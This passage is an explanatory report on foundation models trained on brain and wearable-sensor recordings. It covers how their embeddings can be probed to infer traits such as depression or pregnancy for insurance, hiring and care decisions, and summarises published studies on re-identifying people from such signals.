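# Foundation models trained on neural and physiological data in insurance, employment and clinical access decisions

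## The signals, the models and the decisions

Foundation models for neural and physiological data are machine-learning models that developers train on large collections of brain or body-sensor recordings and then adapt to many tasks. Neural data are measurements of nervous system activity, though laws differ on whether nerves outside the brain and spinal cord count. Physiological data are measurements of the body, such as heart rate, movement or breathing, usually from a wearable device. Researchers have used such recordings to estimate people's age, sex, disease risk, mood and cognitive ability. Most of this work is intended for medicine or personal health. But the same estimates could interest an insurer setting a premium, an employer choosing among applicants or a hospital deciding whom to treat first, and little in the technology restricts an estimate to its original purpose.

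Published results, actual products and conceivable uses are easily confused in this field. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) lists hospital pilots, sleep headbands and brain implants among the early commercial projects, none of which decides who gets a job or an insurance policy. Even the medical results need careful reading, because reports of highly accurate seizure prediction often rely on old recordings from a single site, according to *Large-Scale Foundation Models and AI Systems for Neuroscience* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, discussed such systems in its September 2026 statement, the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI*. It wrote that systems combining AI with neurotechnology can potentially infer hidden mental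 states, and that many of the capabilities it discussed remain uneven.

### What the sensors measure, and who holds the recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record the electrical activity of large numbers of cortical neurons acting in synchrony. It tracks changes within milliseconds. Clinicians have read EEG recordings for decades. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) gives the examples of a neurologist marking the discharges that confirm epilepsy and a technician scoring a night's sleep in 30-second segments. EEG is the gold standard for both tasks, according to *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (2026). Reading the recordings accounts for much of the cost. Experts may spend days searching them for a few seconds or minutes of relevant activity, as Hanley and colleagues note, and good practice often calls for several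 experts to agree. Consumer headbands can be used outside the clinic but produce a noisier signal, because jaw movements, hair and poor skin contact disturb it.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen over seconds. The person has to lie in a scanner, and scanners are expensive. In *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies*, Ooi, Orban and colleagues (2025) budgeted US$500 to $1,000 per scanner hour, plus $500 to $1,000 per participant for recruitment and other overheads. At those rates, a 30-minute scan would cost $750 to $1,500 per person. Thirty minutes was on average the cheapest scan length for reaching a given prediction accuracy, 22% cheaper than the 10-minute scans that many large studies collect. An insurer or employer would struggle to justify spending that much on every applicant,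 so mass screening by fMRI seems much less likely than screening with a watch the applicant already owns.

Watches and rings mostly rely on photoplethysmography (PPG), which shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back. That amount varies with each pulse of blood. *PPG-Distill* (2025) lists applications of PPG that include estimating heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure and detecting irregular heart rhythms. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes. Accelerometers record movement, and the Apple Watch data in *RelCon* (2024) contain 100 readings a second. Some sensors are not worn, such as those the mattress maker Eight Sleep uses to pick up heart signals through the bed. The company has trained a model, *BCG-FM* (2026), on these signals.

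Models often receive much coarser data than the sensor recorded. Google's SensorFM, described in *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues, 2026), takes in one summary per minute, which discards the variation between heartbeats. Apple's behavioural model, described in *Beyond Sensor Data* (Erturk, Kamran and colleagues, 2025), takes in a week at a time of hourly values for 27 quantities, such as step count, walking speed and resting heart rate. Even so, a week of hourly values shows when someone sleeps, how much they move and whether either is changing.

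Hospitals hold many of the older collections. The Temple University Hospital EEG corpus, an archive of routine clinical recordings, covers more than 14,000 patients. Developers have pretrained several leading EEG models on it, including the one in *Taming foundation model with invariance-oriented pre-training for broad-spectrum EEG analysis* (2026). Sleep clinics record brain, heart, muscle and breathing signals together through the night. They supplied most of the 585,000 hours of recordings, from about 65,000 people, used to develop SleepFM, which Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues presented in *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction* (2026).

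The main sources of fMRI data are research cohorts. BrainLM, an early fMRI foundation model, was trained on nearly 80,000 recordings, about 6,700 hours, from the UK Biobank and the Human Connectome Project, according to the summary of the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN Neuroethics Working Group (NEWG) Meeting* (2026). Researchers must apply for access to UK Biobank data, but this requirement no longer does much to limit who can build such a model. The dataset page *open-fmind*, by cbarbano, provides 6,044 hours of scans from 11,379 people in 322 public datasets. In the accompanying paper, *Open-fMIND* (2026), a model pretrained on this open collection performed nearly as well as one pretrained on UK Biobank in most tests. Others have pooled more data, and the largest training set in *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026) has 63,401 recordings.

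Device makers have far more hours of data from far more people. Google pretrained SensorFM on about two billion hours of data from five million Fitbit and Pixel Watch users. Apple's model uses 2.5 billion hours from about 162,000 volunteers in a study the company sponsors. Outside those companies, *Inertia-1* (2026), a fully open project, brings together more than 18.2 million hours of movement data. Collections of brain recordings are far smaller. *NeuroAtlas* (Kontras, Osselaer and colleagues, 2026) introduced the largest EEG benchmark to date, with about 260,000 hours.

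Hanley and colleagues report that Emotiv, a company that sells EEG headsets and neuromarketing, trained a model on its own proprietary data and the Temple archive of hospital EEG recordings. A hospital patient's seizure recording from the early 2000s can therefore help build a commercial model two decades later.

### Foundation models and their vocabulary

Until recently, a developer who wanted to detect seizures in EEG built a model for that task alone. Experts labelled each stretch of recording "seizure" or "non-seizure", and the developer trained the model on the labelled recordings. Such a model might need around 80 hours of EEG. To detect dementia, the developer would have to gather and label new data and train another model.

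Developers first train a foundation model on mostly unlabelled recordings, using exercises whose answers are already in the data, such as filling in a hidden stretch of signal. They can choose a specific task later, such as detecting seizures or dementia, and adapt the model to it, often with few labelled examples. BrainWave, a model for EEG and for recordings from electrodes inside the skull, was first trained on more than 40,000 hours of recordings. The 2021 Stanford paper that introduced the term "foundation model" required only training on broad data and adaptability to a wide range of tasks, a definition that *Recasting Vision-Language Models as EEG Foundation Models for Clinical Neurodiagnostics* (2026) calls relatively modest.

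The name "foundation model" describes how developers made a model and does not guarantee its quality. Kontras and Osselaer found that foundation models built for EEG did not consistently beat general time-series models that had not been trained on any EEG. They concluded that the field does not yet have an EEG model that works out of the box. For insurance, hiring and care, it may matter more that once a pretrained model exists, an organisation needs labelled data from only a modest number of people to try predicting a trait that nobody had in mind when the recordings were made.

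An embedding is the list of numbers into which a model compresses a recording, and it serves as the starting point for later predictions. The model in *Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic Health Age Using Wearables and Blood Biomarkers* (2026) compresses one day of minute-by-minute data from 26 wearable signals, or 37,440 values, into 384 numbers, none of which individually represents "fitness" or "stress".

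A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on embeddings from a "frozen" (unchanged) pretrained model to test what information the embeddings contain. Narayanswamy and colleagues probed SensorFM for 35 targets, ranging from cardiovascular disease to depression. The sensor embeddings predicted better than demographic facts alone in 24 of 30 comparisons. In the other six, demographic facts that an institution could collect on an ordinary application form predicted at least as well as the watch data.

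Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on labelled examples of one task. BrainWave's developers reportedly needed only five examples to adapt the model to detecting early-stage Alzheimer's disease. The term is used a little loosely. Thapa and colleagues describe fine-tuning SleepFM, although they keep its embeddings frozen and train a small network on top.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. SleepFM's AUROC of 0.84 for death means that, given one random patient who died within six years of the sleep study and one who did not, the model ranks the first as higher risk about 84% of the time. It does not mean that 84% of people with high scores die. The ranking is not based on sleep data alone, because the prediction network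 also receives the patient's age and sex.

Pretraining can also contribute less to a high AUROC than one might expect. *Open-fMIND* compared a frozen pretrained model with the same network given random, untrained weights. On brain scans of young adults, the pretrained model predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.945, while the untrained network reached 0.877. For cognitive ability, the correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.415 with pretraining and 0.380 without. A correlation of 0.415 accounts for about 17% of the variation in people's measured scores.

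Researchers in that experiment had measured cognitive ability with tests. When a model estimates it for someone who took no test, it becomes an inferred trait, one that nobody has directly recorded. BrainLM's developers have reported predictions of post-traumatic stress disorder, anxiety and neuroticism, and an institution could treat such a prediction as fact even if the applicant had never disclosed the trait.

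### What makes a decision gatekeeping

A gatekeeping decision grants, prices or denies a person's access to insurance, work or care. An institution makes the decision, the person needs what the institution controls, and the person has little power to refuse the test.

Self-tracking does not meet the first part of the definition, because a runner who checks a watch before training makes the decision alone. Research volunteers can usually decline without penalty, and participants in the Apple study opt in and control which types of data they share. A patient who asks a neurologist to explain her blackouts wants the test, and the clinic uses the result on her behalf. But recordings from all these settings can be kept after their original use ends. Many consumer neurotechnology companies reserve broad rights to pass de-identified brain data to third parties, according to Hanley and colleagues.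 It therefore makes sense to apply the definition to each decision separately, not to the device or the original recording.

Suppose a haulage company requires its truck drivers to wear an EEG headset that estimates fatigue, and takes a driver off the road when the score passes a limit. This is gatekeeping, because the company makes the decision and the driver needs the wages and may lose the job for refusing the headset. It is gatekeeping even though preventing crashes is a good purpose. If the headset only buzzed to warn the driver and kept no record, it would be much closer to self-tracking.

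Suppose a health insurer offers 10% off the premium to customers who share their step counts. The insurer sets the price and people need the cover, so whether the scheme meets the definition depends on how freely they can refuse. Customers who refuse pay the standard price, which the scheme itself can push up. If half the customers take the discount, claims stay the same and the insurer wants the same income, it has to raise the standard premium by about 5%. Those who decline then pay more than they did before the scheme began. A small discount on optional cover probably falls outside the definition, and a large one on cover that people cannot do without falls inside it, but there is no sharp line between them. The type of data also matters, since a daily step total reveals much less than the raw movement recording behind it, and *Inertia-1* includes disease prediction among the uses of such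 recordings.

The start-up Piramidal is working with the Cleveland Clinic to pilot a brain foundation model that helps neurologists read intensive-care patients' EEG in real time. These patients badly need the hospital's care and may be unable to refuse anything, but using the model to help a neurologist spot and treat a seizure is not gatekeeping, because nobody is using the reading to decide whether the patient gets care. It would become gatekeeping if the hospital used the same output to choose who keeps a bed, or if an insurer used it to stop paying.

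### Wrong inferences and unfair uses of right ones

Someone who loses a job or an insurance policy because of a model's score can complain that the inference is wrong, for example because a headset rated an alert driver as drowsy. This is a factual dispute, which could in principle be settled by comparing scores with what actually happened. Better sensors, more representative data and a right to a second test would help prevent or correct such errors.

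The other complaint is that the inference is correct but is still an unfair basis for the decision. Erturk and colleagues, who have health uses in mind, name current pregnancy as one of the health states that wearable data might help to detect. If an employer obtained such a prediction and turned an applicant away because of it, the applicant's complaint would not depend on any error, and a more accurate model would only let the employer discriminate more reliably. The use of predictions about future illness is more contested, and more sleep data will not settle the disagreement. SleepFM predicts dementia with an AUROC of 0.87, and an insurer selling long-term care cover could argue that ignoring such a risk makes other customers pay for it. The person it refuses could answer that nobody chooses to develop dementia and that insurance exists for exactly this misfortune.

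The weight of the two complaints varies by case. Few people would object to a company keeping a truly exhausted driver off the road, so arguments about the fatigue headset will mostly concern its accuracy and what else the company does with the recordings. Objections to inferring pregnancy hardly depend on accuracy. Sometimes the complaints overlap. Erturk and colleagues acknowledge that women, older adults and racial and ethnic minorities are under-represented in the Apple study. If a model trained on such data makes more mistakes about those groups, its errors are also a fairness problem, and a good average score across users could hide them.

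## How a pretrained model turns a recording into a score about a person

A pretrained model turns a recording into embeddings. Someone who holds labels, such as diagnoses or questionnaire answers, then usually fits a much smaller model that converts the embeddings into a score about a person. Few organisations have enough recordings to pretrain a wearable model, but fitting the smaller model takes only stored embeddings, some labels and an ordinary computer.

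### Cleaning the signal and cutting it into patches

Narayanswamy and colleagues document the whole process for Google's SensorFM. The model takes in 34 values per minute from five sensors for pulse, movement, altitude, skin temperature and skin conductance. Some of these values are already interpretations. For instance, a separate algorithm estimates time in deep sleep from movement and heart rate, and its mistakes enter SensorFM as if they were measurements.

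Cleaning removes readings that probably reflect a fault. The developers discard data from periods when the watch was off the wrist, treat blood-oxygen values below 70% as missing and drop any day missing more than 80% of its data. They then rescale each signal by subtracting its average across the training population and dividing by its standard deviation, so a rescaled heart rate of 2 means two standard deviations above that average. Because rescaling compares each person with the training population and not with their own past, someone whose heart rate is usually high still has a high value after cleaning.

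EEG needs different treatment because electrodes also pick up interference, for example from mains electricity. To compare 17 models of electrical brain signals, *Brain4FMs* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2027) filtered out unwanted frequencies, lowered the sampling rate, cut the recordings into short windows and rescaled each channel.

One cleaned day of SensorFM data is a grid of 1,440 minutes by 34 signals, or 48,960 values. The model divides this grid into 2,448 patches, each covering 20 minutes of one signal. A patch plays roughly the role of a word in a language model.

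### Masked pretraining

In masked pretraining, developers hide some of the patches and train the network to reconstruct them. SensorFM's developers hide patches in several ways. Sometimes they hide 80% of them at random. At other times they hide half of the time span, as if the wearer had taken the watch off, or half of the signals, as if a sensor had failed. An encoder turns the visible patches into lists of numbers, and a decoder uses these lists to estimate the hidden values. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the average squared error:

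L = (1/|M|) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)², summed over every i in M

M is the set of values that the sensor recorded and the developers hid, |M| is the number of those values, xᵢ is a recorded value and x̂ᵢ is the network's estimate of it. Gaps that were in the data from the start are excluded because there is no recorded value to compare with the estimate. With 80% of the patches hidden, SensorFM's error on the rescaled data is 0.215, compared with 0.915 when every hidden value is replaced with a mean.

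The network can only fill masked gaps in a recording well by learning regularities, such as heart rate rising with steps. Some regularities are specific to the wearer. A person whose heart rate is high at noon will probably have a high one at three o'clock too, so a network that encodes the wearer's usual heart rate, fitness and bedtime will fill gaps better. Masked pretraining therefore rewards the network for encoding some personal characteristics, even without labels for them.

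Filling gaps is also useful in itself. When the developers deleted an hour from each day of test data, the average daily step count fell from 6,227 to 5,959, and SensorFM's reconstruction raised it to 6,208. If an insurer based a discount on reconstructed totals, part of the count would be an estimate of steps that no sensor recorded.

More pretraining data greatly improved the largest version of SensorFM, but not the smallest. The largest version has about 111 million parameters (adjustable numbers). Its average AUROC across the yes-or-no prediction tasks rose from 0.634 when it was pretrained on data from 5,000 people to 0.752 with data from five million. The smallest version's average stayed at about 0.66 regardless of the amount of data.

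### Contrastive pretraining and identity

Contrastive pretraining does not reconstruct anything. Developers choose pairs of recordings that should receive similar embeddings, and the network learns to place each recording closer to its partner than to the other recordings in the batch. Apple's behavioural model works this way. Erturk and colleagues treat two weeks of data from the same person as a matching pair, and weeks from other people as the contrast. The main part of their loss, known as InfoNCE, is:

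L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(s(aᵢ, bᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(aᵢ, bⱼ)/τ) ]

N is the number of people in the batch, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the outputs of a small extra network applied to the embeddings of two different weeks from person i. s measures how similar two lists of numbers are, and τ is a constant that sets how strongly differences in similarity count. The fraction inside the logarithm can be read as the probability of picking the right partner for aᵢ from the N candidates.

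Suppose a batch holds 192 people. A network that cannot tell them apart gives the right partner a probability of 1 in 192, for a loss of about 5.3. Now suppose τ is 0.1 and training has raised the similarity between a person's two weeks to 0.9, while the similarity to everyone else's weeks is 0.2. The probability of picking the right partner is about 85%, and the loss falls to 0.16.

The training task is thus to recognise the same person in two different weeks. Traits that stay the same within a person and differ between people help with this, such as age, sex, resting heart rate, walking style and chronic illness. A bad night or a stressful deadline does not help, because it probably affects only one of the two weeks. Apple's loss has a second term that pushes each embedding away from its nearest neighbour in the batch, which separates people further. Embeddings trained this way probably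 retain some trace of identity, but re-identification tests are needed to measure how far someone could use them to put a name to an anonymous record.

Developers pair recordings by person because it improves predictions. *Large-scale Training of Foundation Models for Wearable Biosignals* (2023), which describes Apple's earlier pulse-wave and ECG models, compared this method with the more conventional one of pairing two altered copies of the same short recording. Pairing by person gave significantly better predictions for both kinds of signal, probably because many of the things researchers want to predict, such as a history of heart disease, are stable facts about a person. Eight Sleep's *BCG-FM* also pairs recordings by person, using different nights from the same user up to 90 days apart.

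Some evaluations treat stability within a person as a strength. *OmniEEG-Bench* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of ten EEG models, tests whether embeddings of the same participant remain consistent from one session to another. This consistency is useful to a doctor following a patient over several years, but it can also make a recording identifiable after the name has been removed.

A model trained by pairing recordings from the same person can still detect temporary states. Apple's model detects respiratory infections and pregnancies better than simple weekly averages do. Contrastive training can instead pair altered versions of the same signal, as the EEG models SppEEGNet and BIOT do, according to Shen and colleagues. Their training therefore doesn't directly reward matching a person's recordings across different days.

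Neither masked nor contrastive training is better in general. When Erturk and colleagues retrained their best architecture with masking, its average error in estimating age was 6.4 years, compared with about 4 years for the contrastive version at the same stage of development. They suspect that masking made the network concentrate on common measurements, such as step counts, and neglect rare but informative ones, such as estimated aerobic fitness. For EEG, Lu and colleagues found that masked models did better than the alternatives when linear probes were trained on frozen embeddings. But the EEG models also differed in size and data, so the training method may not be the only reason.

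### Models for EEG, fMRI and wearables

Among the 17 models in *Brain4FMs*, ten mainly reconstruct or predict the signal, four are contrastive and three use other or mixed methods. BrainWave, one of the stronger models, is a masked model with a 102-million-parameter encoder. Its developers found that training on both scalp EEG and recordings from inside the skull worked better than on either alone. REVE, another masked model, has a 69-million-parameter encoder. No model leads on every task, and the older LaBraM and CBraMod remain competitive on some with only about 5 million parameters each.

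Lu and colleagues found that larger EEG models did better, as did those pretrained on more datasets. The hours of recording and number of people mattered less. This is weak evidence because it comes from only ten models, but it gives developers a reason to pool recordings from many hospitals and laboratories, each of which collected them under its own terms.

fMRI models typically start from a series of activity values for each region of the brain. BrainLM, from 2023, learned by masked pretraining. Among its successors is BrainGFM, which needed as little as 1% of the usual training data to adapt to new disorders such as ADHD, according to Hanley and colleagues. Yang and colleagues are sceptical of claims that brain models need few or no labelled examples, and call this ability "largely aspirational" in clinical neuroscience.

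Google's first Large Sensor Model (LSM) for wearables was trained on up to 40 million hours of data from 165,000 people. The second version was trained to handle the gaps in recordings that occur when people take their watches off or batteries run out. SensorFM keeps that method and uses 50 times as much data as the first LSM, from wearers in more than 100 countries, with up to ten weeks from each.

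Apple's 2025 behavioural model is the main counterpart trained by contrastive learning. For each hour of the week, its input contains 27 measurements and 27 markers showing which measurements are missing. The network processes the hours forwards and backwards and averages the results into one embedding for the week. The final training run took 16 hours on eight graphics processors (GPUs), or 128 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $256, not counting the many trial runs before it. A competitor would, however, struggle to obtain the 15 million weeks of recordings.

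### From a day on the wrist to a depression score

Suppose a woman wears a Fitbit for four weeks. Each day becomes a grid of 34 signals, and SensorFM's encoder turns every patch with data into a list of numbers. The decoder is no longer needed because there are no hidden patches to reconstruct. Pooling takes the mean and standard deviation of the lists across all patches and days, which produces one long embedding for the four weeks. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, compresses this embedding to 50 numbers, z₁ to z₅₀.

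So far nothing in the process concerns depression. That comes from other people, in this case 4,241 Fitbit users who had answered an eight-question survey about depressive symptoms. About 29% of them scored 10 or more, which the researchers counted as depression. The researchers fitted a linear probe to separate this group from the rest:

score = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₅₀z₅₀

The labels determine only the 50 weights and the constant b, while the encoder's millions of parameters stay frozen. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) then converts the score into a number between 0 and 1. If the woman's score is −0.4, the result is 0.40. An institution could treat this as a 40% risk and compare it with its chosen cut-off, but someone would first have to check that about 40% of people with this result have depression.

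The probe's AUROC was 0.726. A model given only age, sex, body mass index (BMI) and race reached 0.653, so the watch data added some information. The probe still ranks a depressed person below a non-depressed one in more than a quarter of such pairs, and it predicts survey answers rather than a psychiatrist's diagnosis.

A few hundred labelled people are enough to fit such a probe because fitting it means setting only 51 numbers. The researchers repeated their tests with as little as a tenth of the training data, which for depression is about 340 people. With very few labels, basic demographic facts predicted many traits well, and the embeddings overtook them as the number of labels grew. For high blood pressure, with only 360 labelled people in total, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.786, only slightly above the 0.762 for demographic facts alone. An organisation with a few hundred labels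 can therefore score everyone whose embeddings it holds, but the scores may add little to basic demographic facts.

The main alternative is to fine-tune the whole network, which changes the encoder as well as the final layer. This requires more computing, and the resulting model serves one task. Lu and colleagues found that fine-tuning the whole network changed the ranking of EEG models considerably. Frozen embeddings are more convenient for an organisation that wants many predictions from one stored dataset, because it can compute them once and keep them.

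### Reusing the same embedding

Narayanswamy and colleagues used the same frozen encoder for all 35 targets and fitted a separate probe for each. Several would interest an insurer or an employer. The table compares the probes' performance with that of predictions made from age, sex, BMI and race, without any watch data.

| Target | People with labels | AUROC, demographic facts only | AUROC, embedding only |
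|---|---|---|---|
| Depression survey score of 10 or more | 4,241 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Takes medication for depression or anxiety | 8,034 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Currently working | 5,950 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Has Medicaid insurance | 5,940 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Smokes | 1,500 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Has a disability | 5,737 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Medicaid is the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, so the probe gives some indication of a person's finances. The figure for working is the highest in the table, perhaps because a job shapes when people get up and move about. The smoking result is less certain than it looks because only about 120 of the 1,500 people smoked and accuracy varied widely between test groups.

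Age is also easy to recover. The average error was 3.9 years using SensorFM's embeddings and 3.7 years using Apple's. Apple's result may slightly overstate the accuracy, because the watch uses the owner's stated age and sex to calculate some of the inputs. Deleting the age field from a stored dataset therefore does little to hide a person's age. For the largest version of SensorFM, adding demographic facts to the embedding barely improved most predictions, which suggests that the embedding already contained much of that information.

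Apple's researchers used their embeddings to predict 47 facts from intake surveys, including whether people took antidepressants, antipsychotics or opioid painkillers. They also predicted pregnancy, using 430 pregnancies among 385 participants and a comparison group of about 24,000 women under 50. The AUROC was 0.864, and it rose to 0.921 when they added embeddings from pulse recordings. Erturk and colleagues suggest that inferring people's baseline characteristics "without requiring detailed input from users" could be used for personalisation and screening. This might save a health app's users from filling in a form, but an employer who used it on a job applicant would obtain an answer that the applicant had not given.

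Alcohol use is not among SensorFM's 35 targets. To try predicting it, Google would need only a group of users who had reported how much they drink. The attempt might fail, as some probes do. For example, SensorFM's embeddings predicted pre-diabetes with an AUROC of 0.70, lower than the 0.73 from demographic data alone. But trying a probe takes very little effort, and a company can keep the ones that work and drop the rest.

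### New inferences from old recordings

Many privacy promises are purpose limits, which say that data collected for one purpose will not be used for another. The labels used to train a single-task model, such as a seizure detector, show its purpose, but developers collect recordings and train a foundation model before anyone has decided on a purpose.

An organisation that holds embeddings can use them to make a new inference once it has labels for some of the people they came from. Insurers have claims records, and employers have records of sick leave and performance. If either also held embeddings, it could fit a probe to predict future claims or absences without asking anyone to wear a new sensor or sign a new form. The sources for SensorFM and Apple's model document this kind of work only in research, not by insurers or employers. The law may well require fresh consent for a new use, but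 the technology does not enforce this. Deleting the original recordings would not prevent a new use, because the probe uses the embeddings, not the recordings.

Individual refusal also offers limited protection, because a model can learn from one group's labels and then score other people. Someone who declines to answer a depression survey can still receive a depression score from a model trained on the answers of 4,241 other people.

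In one experiment, Google's researchers gave a chatbot SensorFM's predictions about 31 people and had it write a health summary for each. The predictions covered depression scores and sleep problems, which the researchers couldn't check because the dataset contained only metabolic test results. They describe predicting unknown labels as a main strength of their method. Four physicians rated the quality of the summaries, and their ratings showed no statistically significant difference between summaries based on predictions and those based on the available test results. A reader may therefore have little reason to suspect that parts of such a summary are estimates.

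Fitting the probes no longer takes much expert time. In another experiment, AI agents wrote and tested the probe code, running about 30,500 trials across the 35 targets on ordinary processors. Their solutions beat the simple linear probes on 28 targets.

The wording of consent forms matters more when later uses are this easy to add. The five million people whose data went into SensorFM agreed that their de-identified data could serve "research and development of new health and wellness products and services". This wording specifies no trait, so it could cover an estimate of depression as well as a sleep score. The terms that participants in Apple's research agreed to, by contrast, kept the researchers from releasing their model. Outsiders therefore cannot compute embeddings with it, but this does not limit how many probes Apple itself could fit.

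## Whether people can be re-identified from their signals

The people whose data trained SensorFM agreed to its use in de-identified form, without names or other direct identifiers. How well this protects them depends on how distinctive the remaining signals are and on what else the data holder knows. Researchers can often tell that two brain scans or two EEG sessions came from the same person. Identifying that person usually requires a named recording, a photograph or some personal details, which a stranger rarely has but an employer or insurer may.

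### Matching, naming, inferring and detecting

Suppose a hospital publishes brain recordings without names, and one came from a patient called Anna. An attacker who discovers that this recording and one from a sleep study came from the same person has matched them, but may not know whose they are. Re-identification means attaching Anna's name to the recording. Attribute inference means estimating something the recording does not state, such as sex or depression risk, and it requires neither a match nor a name. Membership inference means working out that Anna's data helped train a particular model. If the developers trained that model only on heart-failure patients, the attacker also learns that Anna has heart failure.

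Matching and naming are easy to confuse because they use the same procedure, as Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*. The attacker compares an unnamed recording with a set of reference recordings and picks the most similar one. If the reference recordings are labelled with names, the attacker also gets a name.

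Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues (2026), in *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*, complain that many papers claiming "re-identification" show only that brain data are distinctive. Their panel of imaging researchers rated 34 types of brain data on how easily someone could tell individuals apart and, separately, how easily someone could name them. The panel classed only one type, unaltered structural MRI and CT scans, as identifiable. It classed 20 types as distinctive but hard to link to a name, and 13 as low risk on both counts. The group wanted to make data sharing easier, so its members had some interest in giving low ratings.

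Mass General Brigham's *Protecting Brain Data Amid Rise in Neurotechnologies* describes neural data as often harder to de-identify than other health information. The panel's ratings support this for scans that show a face. For most other brain data, the ratings suggest that people are fairly easy to tell apart but hard to name.

### Brain scans

To identify a person by connectome fingerprinting, researchers divide the brain into regions, calculate how strongly activity in each pair is correlated, and search other scans for the most similar set of correlations. Finn and colleagues (2015) matched resting fMRI scans from two days with up to 95% accuracy among 126 people. *Spine-prints* recounts this result and notes that accuracy varies with the length of the scans and the time between them.

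Deleting the most revealing connections from brain-scan data would probably not prevent re-identification. Byrge and Kennedy (2019), in *High-accuracy individual identification using a “thin slice” of the functional connectome*, analysed about 3,300 scans and found that as few as 40 of 64,620 connections were enough to identify individuals. No particular connections were necessary, and even small random samples of connections could identify people.

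*The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026) reports a larger test, in which researchers cut the scans of 955 people into segments and searched for each segment's nearest neighbour. With raw connectivity data, the nearest neighbour came from the same person 87% of the time. The segments came from the same set of scans, so this result provides little evidence about matching people months or years later.

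In the same experiment, not every embedding revealed identity. Embeddings from BrainLM and another fMRI model, Brain-JEPA, matched at most 0.4% of segments, which is about chance. Compression alone does not explain this, because raw connectivity data reduced to 768 numbers, the length of BrainLM's embedding, still matched 84%. But the embeddings protect identity partly because they hold little useful information about individuals. Predictions of cognitive ability from the smaller BrainLM's embeddings correlated at only 0.05 with measured scores, compared with 0.39 for predictions from raw connectivity.

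Models of brain anatomy leak much more identifying information. Bajar and colleagues tested five publicly available encoders on repeated structural MRI scans from two groups, many of whom had Alzheimer's disease. One group had 150 people, scanned over several years, and the other had 69, with two weeks to two years between visits. Using embeddings from the most revealing model, AnatCL, which had not been trained to recognise people, the researchers matched 92% of scans to the right person in the larger group and 99% in the smaller one. Random guessing would have succeeded about 1% of the time.

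The least revealing model, SAM-Med3D, still matched 14% of scans in the larger group and 78% in the smaller one. Its developers trained it to outline organs, which may explain the lower figures, but the models also differed in design and scan preparation. Even without a foundation model, fifteen conventional anatomical measurements matched 75% of scans in the larger group and 99.9% in the smaller one.

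A structural scan also records the shape of the face, so it can be matched to a photograph instead of a second scan. Jwa, Koyejo and Poldrack (2024), in *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data*, describe how Schwarz and colleagues reconstructed faces from the MRI scans of 84 people and used Microsoft's face-recognition software to compare them with photographs. The software ranked the correct scan first for 70 people, or 83%. In a later study with 157 people and newer software, the figure was 97%. Pernet and colleagues report that Prakaashana and colleagues (2025) achieved rates of up to 59% with free software and 92–98% with commercial systems among 182 people. In all these experiments, the right person was among the candidates, which a real attacker cannot assume.

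### Brainwaves, heartbeats and movement

In small groups, it is often easy to match EEG sessions recorded at different times to the same person. In *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG*, Muhaimin and Nagarajan (2026) used recordings of people imagining movements, training attack models on one session and testing them on another. The best attack assigned 90.8% of short recordings to the right person, both in a group of nine people and in a group of 54. When the researchers pooled the evidence from many short recordings, they linked sessions with 100% accuracy in the smaller group and 90.7% in the larger one.

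The largest test of EEG as a way to log in had less impressive results. Fallahi, Arias-Cabarcos and Strufe (2025), in *Advancing Brainwave-Based Biometrics*, used 6,007 sessions from 345 people, collected with three laboratory headsets. They trained their system on 230 people and tested it on 100 others. Their main measure was the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the system accepts impostors as often as it rejects the right person. This was 6.7% for sessions a day apart and 14.3% after a year. When set to accept only 0.1% of impostors, the system rejected the right person about half the time with four seconds of EEG.

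Changing the equipment made matching harder. The equal error rate was about 12.5% between two of the headsets but 39–44% between another pair, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The training data included very few people who had worn both headsets in that second pair, so more data might improve the result. Using only the four electrode positions of a Muse 2 consumer headband raised the overall error rate from 10.3% to 18.2%. Matching a hospital EEG to a consumer headband recording is therefore probably harder than the small laboratory studies suggest.

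Heart and movement signals are distinctive too. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2026) notes that ECG traces have a stable individual shape, which researchers have used for biometric recognition. For wearables that record pulse, heart rate and movement, *Navigating open data sharing and privacy in the age of clinical AI* reports high matching accuracy in all the studies it reviewed, even from small fragments of data. *Sharing digital health data responsibly* discusses the WristPrint study and reports that detailed wrist-movement recordings can identify people during walking, exercise and even stationary activities.

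Coarser activity data reveal much less on their own. Na, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets*, used records from 14,451 people who had worn a movement sensor for a week. They trained models on 20-minute movement totals from Monday to Wednesday, then tried to match the Thursday and Friday totals to the right people. Activity data alone matched about 6% of the 4,720 adults in the first survey, or roughly 280 people, which is far better than chance. Six demographic facts alone matched about 81% of adults, and adding the activity data raised this to about 95%.

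### What foundation models reveal about people and training sets

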